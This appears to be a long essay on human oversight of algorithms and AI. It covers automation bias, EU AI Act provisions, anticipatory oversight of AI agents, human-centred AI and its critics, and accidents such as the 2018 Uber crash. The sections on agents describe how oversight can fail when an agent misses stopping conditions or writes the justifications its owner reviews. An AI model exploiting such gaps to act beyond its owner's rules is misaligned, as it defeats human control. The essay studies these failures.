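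Some of Green's evidence suggests that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect use a program that scores the risk to each child. An evaluation found that they overrode many of its erroneous scores. A plausible explanation is that they had also heard the caller's allegations and could compare the score with them. Green also accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate. Whether the judges' overrides were harmful depends on accuracy and also on how many people should await trial in jail.

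Second, Green argues that oversight policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their discretion. It upheld the sentence of a defendant named Loomis, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence. If the score may change a sentence, he argues, the court should have asked whether the program was good enough to influence how long someone spends in prison, which a judge's discretion does not establish.

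Oversight also shifts blame onto the people doing the overseeing. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers could have been more careful, but the chief and the companies had put such a system into use. Madeleine Elish calls someone in the officers' position a "moral crumple zone".

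There is less evidence for the claim about legitimacy than for the claim about ability. Green shows that agencies and courts point to human oversight when they defend an algorithm, but not that they would have abandoned it without that oversight. His most robust point does not depend on what overseers can do. Even if an overseer caught every false match, people could still object to the police scanning faces in public at all, and the oversight might make their objection harder to press.

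### Institutional oversight, with an invented example

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which has two stages. An agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in a decision, with evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public or an elected body must then review and approve that justification before the agency can use the algorithm. Green does not want to ban algorithms from government or let them run without an overseer.

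In an invented example, a county gives hardship grants to tenants who cannot afford their rent, and a company offers the county a program that checks applicants' incomes and recommends who should get a grant.

In the first stage, the county checks whether the program crosses a "red line", meaning a use so objectionable that no safeguard could justify it, and decides that it does not. The county then considers how much discretion each decision needs and how far it can trust the program. Comparing an applicant's income with the legal limit takes little discretion, and the program does it accurately, so under Green's scheme it could do most of that work with light supervision.

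Deciding whether someone's hardship is exceptional takes much more judgement. In the county's tests, the program's recommendations on hardship were reliable for wage earners but poor for the self-employed. Caseworkers should therefore decide self-employed people's cases without the program. They should normally do the same for wage earners, unless experiments show that the program helps.

After a trial with members of the public, the county gives its caseworkers 100 closed wage-earner cases for which a panel of senior staff has agreed on the right answers. The caseworkers get 80 right on their own, and the program gets 85 right on its own. Caseworkers who see the program's recommendations get 83 right, because they accept 80 of its 85 correct recommendations but catch only 3 of its 15 incorrect ones.

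The program has improved the caseworkers' decisions, but the county cannot tell tenants that a caseworker will catch the program's mistakes, because caseworkers miss 12 out of 15. The plan therefore fails Green's test, which would require both better decisions and overseers who can do their job. The county then asks caseworkers to write down their own decision before they see the recommendation, a method that has improved results in some real experiments. They now accept 82 of the good recommendations and catch 8 of the bad ones, so they get 90 decisions right.

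In the second stage, the county publishes these results and a plan to track overrides and check them for discrimination. The elected council holds a public meeting, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does before a city department may use surveillance technology. A tenants' group objects that the "right" answers came from the staff who have always run the scheme, and that nobody asked the tenants those staff had refused. The council can reject the program, or approve it for wage earners only and ask for another test with a different panel.

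An agency might resist because of the work involved. The invented county had to run three rounds of tests for one grant, and it would presumably have to repeat at least some of them whenever the company updated the program. Public approval may also do little to protect people whom most voters dislike or ignore, as benefit claimants often are, because a majority could vote for a harsh program even if they fully understood what it does.

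EU law already contains a weaker version of the first stage. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and some companies, including banks that score borrowers, to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe their oversight measures. But they do not have to show that their overseers catch errors, and no elected body has to approve the assessment. Article 14 is stricter than Green's proposal in one respect, because it requires human oversight of high-risk systems however simple the decision. Green would let an algorithm decide alone where it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

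### What the law can ask of an overseer

Some legal scholars accept the evidence on automation bias and ask how lawmakers can use it. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), point out that Article 14 only requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of the bias. A regulator would struggle to establish whether a loan officer "remains aware" of it. Awareness also does not guarantee that overseers will resist the bias. The doctors in Pakistan had learned to be critical of AI and still did worse when its advice was bad.

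Laux and Ruschemeier also think Article 14's focus on providers is too narrow. Automation bias depends on both a system's design and the setting in which someone uses it, but the company that sells a scoring program does not decide how many files an officer gets. They question whether the law should address the risk of bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. They propose that the technical standards that spell out the Act's requirements refer to current research on how people work with AI. That would be a smaller reform than Green's, and it would not help with a system that an agency should not be using at all.

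The EDPS, drawing on 2024 work by Sterz and colleagues, sets out four necessary conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to overrule the system, and "fitting intentions", which means trying to prevent harm.

Two of its cases show how an overseer can have formal power but lack the other things oversight requires. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes, so in practice they had little agency. In Australia, an automated scheme known as Robodebt sent welfare recipients debt notices based on mismatched income data. Employees had the power to stop a notice, but many passed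 notices on without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

The EDPS makes the organisation responsible for meeting most of these conditions. It recommends sufficient time for review, protection for staff who overrule a system, and outside audits. An employer can also have a second person check important decisions, or plant test cases, as airports do when they insert fictional threats into X-ray images to keep screeners alert and measure what they miss. The bank could plant a bad score, and its directors would learn much more from the result than from a count of signatures. Agreement rates are harder to interpret. An audit found that Spanish police followed a program's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95 per cent of cases, which might mean that the officers were passive or that the program was usually right.

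The European Data Protection Supervisor lists the belief that explanations improve oversight among its "flawed assumptions", but also recommends that systems be explainable. It partly reconciles the two by favouring models simple enough for a person to follow, such as decision trees, over explanations added to a model that nobody can follow.

In 2023, Laux also proposed designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may fail, be biased or serve their own interests, and the EDPS includes his proposal among its practical approaches. Organisations would justify each system in writing, rotate the people who supervise it, have several people decide together, and publish tests of how well the oversight works. People harmed by a decision could challenge it in court. The EDPS warns that such checks may fail if the organisation's own norms are biased, and the JRC's interviews suggest that this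 is a real danger.

The EDPS cites Green and largely agrees with him on the main question. It concludes that human oversight cannot repair a system that is unreliable or violates fundamental rights, and that institutions should add reviews such as public evaluation and approval before deployment.

### Setting the rules in advance for AI agents

The overseers discussed so far each had a particular recommendation to accept or reject. An AI agent plans and carries out many steps toward a goal by itself, so its overseer may never get such a choice. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, including Laux, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and turns down unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She would gain little from the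 agent if she approved every action, but if she reviewed only general patterns, she could discover too late that it had offended a collaborator or revealed unpublished results.

They suggest that she do much of the overseeing before the agent starts. She would write what they call a *normative agenda*, a set of rules, constraints and values, and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. It might let the agent decline routine invitations, forbid it to mention unpublished work, and require it to refer every journalist to her. Afterwards she would inspect the agent's logs and justifications, and revise the agenda. She could still intervene while it was working, but mostly when one of her conditions was met.

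The idea builds on Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans a task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the work, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. People are worst at monitoring, so Baum and colleagues shift the effort to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. A human assistant would pick up much of the agenda from conversation and from working in the group, but people cannot rely on an agent to do so. It may follow each instruction perfectly while ignoring the reasons behind them, such as keeping collaborators' trust.

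This might not satisfy Article 14, which concerns oversight while a system is in use. Baum and colleagues think it arguably would, because they count writing the agenda for a task as part of the agent's operation. They also hold that the woman must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, since she could have taken precautions earlier. That might seem to recreate the problem of blame that Green described, especially where an employee has to write the agenda for an agent that management chose. But they assign responsibility differently for failures to specify the right rules, to translate them into the system, to make the agent comply and to inspect what it did.

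One objection they consider is that anticipatory oversight gives people an "illusion of control". In the example, an owner who has written thoughtful rules may feel in charge of an agent that misreads them. Her inspection depends partly on justifications the agent produced, and after a day's work there may be several hundred actions to check. The stopping conditions have a similar weakness, because they work only if the agent recognises that one applies. The EDPS lists the expectation that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations as a flawed assumption. If the agent does not recognise that a message is from a journalist, it will not refer the message to its owner, and she will have no particular reason to look for it. This is another case of the omission error. An experiment could measure it by planting mistakes among the messages the agent does not refer and counting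 how many the owner finds.

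## Human-centred AI as a design programme and the critique of its assumptions

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but it does not describe what such a system would look like. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and a pioneer of research on human-computer interaction, has tried to describe one in his programme of human-centred AI, which aims to build machines that do a great deal automatically while a person stays in charge. His is probably the strongest case a designer has made for the premise of human control, because it does not depend on finding more vigilant overseers. Shneiderman cites Bainbridge's ironies as a reason to build different machines.

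### Two dimensions instead of one

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan, the theorist of supervisory control, and his co-author Verplank set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. On this scale, people can get more automation only by giving up control.

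Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls the scale "mind-limiting", although he had repeated it in his own textbooks. He puts automation on one axis and human control on another, so a design can score high on both, low on both, or high on only one. He illustrates the four combinations with familiar devices and four ways of giving a hospital patient pain relief.

| | Low automation | High automation |
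|---|---|---|
| High human control | Piano. The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents overdosing. | Camera. The patient squeezes a trigger, software chooses a suitable dose, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps. |
| Low human control | Mousetrap. A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals. | Airbag. A machine chooses the doses from the time of day and body sensors, which cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. |

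A phone camera sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands. The user still sees the picture before taking it, can tap the screen to correct the focus, and can crop or brighten the result. An airbag has to deploy before anyone could approve it, so its makers must replace human control with careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. People play the piano for the satisfaction of mastering it, which automation would take away.

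Shneiderman therefore recommends high scores on both axes for complex, poorly understood tasks in changing conditions, not for every task. Once conditions become standard, as in a lift shaft, the machine can do more with less supervision.

Shneiderman also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose anti-stall software relied on a single sensor. The designers believed the software could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and the pilots were not trained to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes. He approves of ignition locks that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars, and of interlocks that prevent pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the landing gear registers that the plane is on the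 ground.

To keep people in control of highly automated machines, he recommends a continuous display of what the machine is working on, quick and reversible actions, feedback on everything users do, and reports on progress and completion. He also recommends audit trails, an organisation that reports its own near misses, and independent oversight. His programme is therefore broader than interface design, though he works out the interface in most detail.

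### Why the camera is an easy case

The camera scores high on both axes partly because the user and the machine control different things. The user chooses the subject and the moment, and the camera sets the aperture. For any single decision, such as where to focus, only one of them can determine the result. Shneiderman has shown that a whole device need not trade control for automation, but a designer still has to decide whether the user or the machine takes precedence in each decision.

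The camera's user also sees a mistake at once and can take another picture, whereas a loan officer waits years to learn whether a borrower repaid and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have. The bank could give the officer an excellent display, with a slider to show how the score would change if the applicant earned more and a button to reverse the decision. This would help the officer understand and control the program, but it wouldn't show whether the decisions were right.

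Shneiderman also uses a single axis for "human control", which does not show how control is divided among the people involved. In the simple version of the pain pump, the patient controls the timing and amount of medication within safe limits. In the advanced version, software chooses the dose and the hospital monitors from a control centre. Human control may be high overall, but the patient's share has arguably fallen. Shneiderman says that researchers still need to develop objective measures of control and autonomy. Until they do, a manufacturer can place its product in the favoured corner largely by asserting that it belongs there.

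### The responses in Issues in Science and Technology

Shneiderman made his argument to policymakers in *Human-Centered AI* (2021), an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. He traces the dispute to public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that could use information about their users' interests to act unprompted, while Shneiderman wanted users to be able to see what their software was doing and direct it themselves.

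He attributes the difference to two philosophies. Rationalists, in his account, trust formal rules and algorithms, while empiricists watch people at work and revise their designs. He thinks rationalists dominate AI research and tend to see a "human in the loop" as a grudging concession. His slogan is "Humans in the group; computers in the loop", meaning that people already work with colleagues and supervisors, and computers should support them there. For an older person who struggles to clear the table, he suggests a small dishwasher beside the table instead of a robot that carries the plates away.

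Both responses in *Maintaining Control Over AI* (2021) supported him. One came from an organisation that had compared countries' AI policies by democratic criteria. The organisation wanted the same empirical approach applied to policy, with formal assessments before a system is deployed and public reports afterwards. It offered as a model the annual reports that the US Congress has required since first authorising electronic surveillance in criminal investigations.

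In the other response, academics at Arizona State University, the University of Wollongong and Imperial College London asked for "human values first" where Shneiderman had put humans first. They wanted designers to involve everyone with a stake in a system, not only its users, and regulators to consider people with "little or no voice of their own". Their proposal is sympathetic to Shneiderman's approach, but it points to the gap in the pain pump example, since the person at the controls may not be the person with most at stake.

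A year later, the magazine published sharper criticism in *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (Taylor, 2022), a review of Shneiderman's book on the subject. Taylor, who designs robots for hospitals, rejects his view that computers should be tools and never teammates. She argues that some jobs need a machine with a body, such as the Da Vinci surgical robot, which works through smaller incisions than a surgeon's hands would need. The example does little to weaken his view, because a surgeon operates the robot and Shneiderman expects such surgical devices to spread. It does show how much the missing measures matter, because Taylor classes this kind of surgery as high control with low automation, whereas Shneiderman had cited surgical robots as automation that gives surgeons finer control.

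Her practical objection is harder to answer. The approach needs designers, engineers, managers and policymakers, who need time to learn to work together, and many organisations have neither the staff nor the time.

### Ryan's question about "the human"

Unlike these writers, Mark Ryan, who studies digital ethics at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, doubted that AI should put humans at the centre. For *We're only human after all* (Ryan, 2024), he searched a database of academic papers, found 334 results on human-centred AI and selected 20 papers with enough detail about its values to analyse. He identified five common claims, three about the human who is supposed to be at the centre and two about progress and control.

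He draws on *The Order of Things* (1966) by the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Foucault argued that each period has unspoken rules, which he called an *episteme*, about what can count as knowledge. Renaissance scholars looked for resemblances between things, while scholars in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries sorted things into orderly classes. From around 1800, human beings became an object of science in biology, economics and the study of language, so people were both the investigators and what was being investigated.

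In this sense Foucault called "man" a recent invention. People existed earlier, but they might have understood themselves as mortals, vassals or souls awaiting judgement. Without predicting human extinction, he thought the modern idea could also disappear, "like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea".

If Foucault is right, there is no settled "human" for designers to put at the centre. Ryan has three worries about assuming one. Some writers look forward to a merger of human and artificial intelligence, and if augmented people became the standard, those who could not or would not use AI might be valued less. Calling one set of values more human than another also risks treating a particular culture's values as universal. Designing only for humans leaves out other species.

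He also argues that AI has always had humans at its centre, because people build it for people. When he searched the web for "machine centred AI", he found only pages about human-centred AI, and he concluded that its advocates had invented the position they oppose. Shneiderman's call for a "Second Copernican Revolution" to put humans at the centre is easy to criticise, because Copernicus moved the Earth out of the centre.

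Other critics have reached similar conclusions from different starting points. *Making sense of the human in human-centered AI* (2025) finds that prominent texts in the field treat the human as universal, individual and exceptional, among other traits, and uses Hannah Arendt's philosophy to argue that they neglect political life. Braun and Meacham (2024), in *A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI*, draw on the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard for a broader view of the human that includes vulnerability and novelty. *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (2025) claims that all AI implicates human cognition, which is close to Ryan's point that people are already in AI, but it concludes instead that engineers must stop hiding this human contribution if they want to centre people at all.

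Part of Ryan's criticism does not apply to Shneiderman. The talk of merging with machines comes mainly from other writers, and Shneiderman insists that people and computers are different. The view he opposed was also real, since Maes favoured software that acts on its own initiative. Ryan is right that she, too, wanted to serve people. She and Shneiderman disagreed about who should act, so "machine-centred" is a poor name for her position.

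### AI and the story of progress

Foucault also rejected the idea that history moves steadily from ignorance to enlightenment. He saw breaks in which one way of thinking replaces another without necessarily improving on it. Ryan finds the opposite assumption in writing on human-centred AI, which presents AI as the latest tool in a long human advance and does not treat opting out as a serious possibility. He suggests that people also study technologies that societies banned or restricted, such as the pesticide DDT and ozone-damaging CFCs.

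In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, Shneiderman (2022) places AI in a sequence with fire, horse-drawn wagons and steam engines. But he presents these as problems of control, which allows that people handled some of them badly. His plan to learn from failures would make little sense if he thought improvement was automatic. Ryan's criticism applies better to what Shneiderman leaves out. Someone can follow his method to build a safe and controllable version of a product without ever asking whether anyone should build it.

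### When the person in control is the source of the bias

Finally, Ryan criticises the claim that more human control will reduce harmful bias. According to the literature he reviewed, bias comes from the data people produce and from how they design algorithms and interpret the results. He finds it inconsistent to propose more human involvement as the solution.

A hypothetical case at the bank shows where he is right. Suppose the scoring program recommends 100 loans in each of two districts, and the applicants are equally creditworthy. The loan officer distrusts people from the northern district and overrules the program for 30 of them, but for only 5 in the south. The 25 extra refusals happen only because the officer can intervene, so removing that power would remove this particular bias. The judges in Green's evidence who were harsher towards Black defendants are a real example of this problem.

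Even so, the prescription is consistent, because one person can correct another's mistake. If the bank logs every override, a manager can compare 30 refusals with 5 and ask the officer for reasons. Shneiderman recommends such logs, and his category of excessive human control could cover a prejudiced officer as well as a drunk driver, although his own examples are all physical accidents. The case does refute the simple version of the claim, in which adding control reduces bias no matter who receives it. The manager might share the officer's prejudice, and then no one would act on the pattern in the log.

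Ryan also offers a deeper explanation, based on Foucault's account of a form of power that sorts people into categories and ties them to the identities it assigns. Ryan thinks AI does this on an enormous scale, and that harmful bias often comes from the sorting itself rather than from a lack of human control. This explanation fits the Austrian employment service that Prietl described, where a job-seeker's group determined how much help they could get. It fits the loan officer less well, because the officer sorted people by district without AI.

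### What a test can settle

Shneiderman could reply that he makes claims about particular interfaces, which researchers can test without first agreeing on what a human being is. A hospital can compare patients who control their own pump with patients on a fixed drip, and count the overdoses and the hours in pain. The bank could let some officers override the program freely, require others to give a reason, and measure the difference between districts. Ryan argues from texts and offers no comparable evidence, and he acknowledges that Foucault gives little guidance on what to do instead.

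This is a good reply to the objection that the vagueness of "the human" makes the whole programme useless, but it doesn't answer whose control a designer should increase. A test can show that officers make better decisions with a new display, but the bank chose what "better" means, and the applicants had no say. A test of two pumps or two displays also can't show whether the product should exist.

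Ryan's charge of "human-washing", that companies can endorse human-centred AI and look ethical without changing much, also still holds. Shneiderman asks for independent oversight, which would make this harder, but inspectors would need the measures of control that Shneiderman says researchers have yet to develop.

### A device that works while nobody watches

Shneiderman wrote about devices that mostly respond to a person who is present. The correspondence agent that Baum and colleagues described in 2026 is closer to what Maes had in mind in 1997, because it acts on its own initiative, based on what its owner has told it about her interests.

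The two-dimensional picture can accommodate a machine that works alone. Shneiderman counts a dishwasher as under its user's control, although the user may leave the room once it starts. The user chooses a programme, the machine does one of a few predictable things, and the user can stop it halfway to add another plate. The correspondence agent, by contrast, could do many things that its owner did not foresee, and she cannot take back an email that a collaborator has already read.

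The agent is also hard to place on the chart. Its automation is high throughout. Its owner's control is high in the morning, when she writes the rules, and low for the next several hours unless the agent stops to ask her something. In the evening she can read the log and change the rules, but only for the following day. A single point cannot show these changes in control, and an average would be misleading because most of the harm would occur when her control is lowest.

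Shneiderman's advice on design is more useful here than his chart. The agent could hold every outgoing message for an hour, so that its actions stay reversible for longer, and show its owner a list of what it is about to send. These changes would give her back some control, but they would slow replies and take more of her attention. If she wants the agent to send messages immediately, then while it does so it is closer to the airbag than to the camera, and by Shneiderman's own standard its makers would need to test it as extensively as an airbag. Testing the agent would be harder, because airbag makers can specify in advance what counts as a crash.

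## The 2018 Uber test-car death and who was held responsible

Uber's self-driving test cars had a human operator in the driver's seat. Uber told operators to watch the road and the driving system, hold their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49. KPBS (2019) reported that she was crossing the street with her bicycle away from any crosswalk.

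The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates such accidents to prevent others and does not assign legal blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
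|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registers an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
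| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and begins a one-second hold on braking | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Hold ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

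The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The sensors had worked, and the system had tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds. But whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's past locations, so it never detected that she was moving steadily across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

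Uber's engineers deliberately delayed braking by one second because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. This gave the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, the system would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would slow the car gently and sound an alarm, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to react.

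The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and emergency braking. Uber disabled these whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The Volvo system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact. Its automatic braking would have avoided hitting her in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

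The operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. But the tablet recorded no interaction at that time, and a streaming company's records showed her account playing a television show throughout the trip. She had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards a colleague standing in for Herzberg and could see the colleague from 637 feet away, a distance that takes nearly ten seconds to cover at 45 mph. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

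### What the Board found and whom prosecutors charged

The Board named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly affected by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

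Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Until the autumn of 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. Uber could have reviewed video of its operators but rarely did. The Board found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage.

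Arizona's rules also depended on whether an operator was in the car. Under an order the governor issued 17 days before the crash, a company testing cars with nobody aboard had to declare in writing that the cars met federal safety standards or had an exemption, and that they could reach a reasonably safe state if the system failed. Uber made no declaration because companies with an operator aboard didn't have to. A declaration would have been weak protection, since the state had no process for verifying it, but Arizona still accepted a human overseer in place of evidence about the car. Ben Green found the same pattern in government algorithms.

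In March 2019, eight months before the Board adopted its findings, the county attorney handling the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled out of court with members of Herzberg's family, but Vasquez was the only person convicted of a crime.

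### Elish's concept and Three Mile Island

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described this kind of outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016), which she first posted two years before the crash. She added the Tempe crash to the later journal version. A car's crumple zone deforms in a collision to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can serve a similar purpose when the system fails, by absorbing the blame despite having had limited control. This protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

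One of her two main cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, letting more water drain away. The backup pipes were useless because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed its position. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They decided there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

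Newspapers reported that the main cause was human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems, but wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects that "human error" in such accounts means only the operators' error. It leaves out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe.

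### Air France Flight 447

Her other case shows more clearly how automation can put an operator in this position. On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The pilot's controls in an A330 send instructions to a computer, which moves the wing and tail surfaces. Normally the computer blocks any command that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where they spent more time monitoring the systems than handling the plane.

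Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot needed that measurement, so it disconnected, and the computer's protection against stalling was lost too. One of the junior pilots, probably panicking, pulled back on the stick, which raised the nose. The correct response to a stall is to push the nose down. The angle of the wings to the air, which should have been about 3 degrees, passed the stalling point of 10 and eventually reached 41.

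At that angle the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel the other's inputs through his own stick, so neither knew that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the tubes froze.

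Automation had done the routine flying, so the pilots had little practice when they had to take over, just as the plane's instruments were least reliable. Bainbridge had warned of this loss of skill in 1983. Yet the rules treat pilots as if they had been in full control all along. Elish cites an American regulation, consistently upheld by courts, that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Under certification rules, an autopilot counts as functioning correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Nobody certifies the pilot and autopilot together, so if the combination fails, officially only the pilot can have failed.

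French courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. It found negligence but no certain causal link to the deaths, according to Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025). On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies and called them "solely and entirely responsible". ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge, who said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them" and that the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which they acted. Airbus had underestimated the problem with the sensors and had not properly informed crews, and Air France had not trained its pilots for it.

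The appeal court therefore treated the pilots' mistakes as part of the chain of causation from the companies' failures to the deaths. The ruling is not final, because both companies said they would appeal.

### Does the concept fit Tempe?

The concept applies only if the operator had little usable control and people with at least as much control escaped their share of the blame. It would be uninformative if it covered every operator who gets blamed. Evidence that the operator could easily have prevented the accident, or that the blame reached the designers and managers, would count against applying it.

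Elish herself gives a counterexample. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer rather than the technicians. She points out that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction, that the machine had plainly failed to do what its makers intended, and that the facts emerged slowly rather than after one dramatic event. Her evidence that people blamed the operators in the other cases is weaker, consisting largely of a few headlines and news reports. These show that operator blame was a prominent story, but not how many people believed it.

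Vasquez had more usable control than the pilots of Flight 447, who faced contradictory alarms. She only had to look up and brake. Elish wrote before the Board's final report and left open whether Vasquez had been looking at the tablet or her phone. Later evidence points to the phone, so Vasquez bears part of the blame.

Although each operator decided whether to look at a phone, Uber had 254 operators in Tempe alone and could expect that some of them would. In the 11 months to February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it seldom checked. The Board described Vasquez's prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention when they monitor a machine that usually works. Unlike Vasquez, Uber could have planned for this by assigning a second operator or leaving Volvo's emergency braking on.

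The operator was also the first to be blamed. The day after the crash, the San Francisco Chronicle published an interview in which Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the backup driver were possible. Arizona's governor did suspend Uber's testing, and the Board severely criticised the company. But the criminal outcome closely fits Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone. The courts held Vasquez responsible for her own failure, and no one for the decisions that had allowed one person's failure to kill someone. The concept is therefore more useful for judging how far an operator's blame exceeds their control than for identifying innocent operators.

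### The Tesla verdict

Unlike a criminal court, a civil jury can divide fault by percentage. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. While he reached down for his phone, the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

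In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a pedestrian's death in a Model S crash, without finding the driver blameless. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), which cited the American outlet Electrek.

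Tesla has asked the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, to throw out the verdict. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla. If the verdict stands, they want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, or about $129 million. A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, as Kang (2026) reports in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*.

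The dead woman's estate and Angulo reply that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). This matters for the premise of human control because a driver who wrongly believes that a car can drive itself safely has less reason to use the control he has. Tesla continued to blame McGee's recklessness in a filing (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, dated 9 November).

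### Cars with no driver

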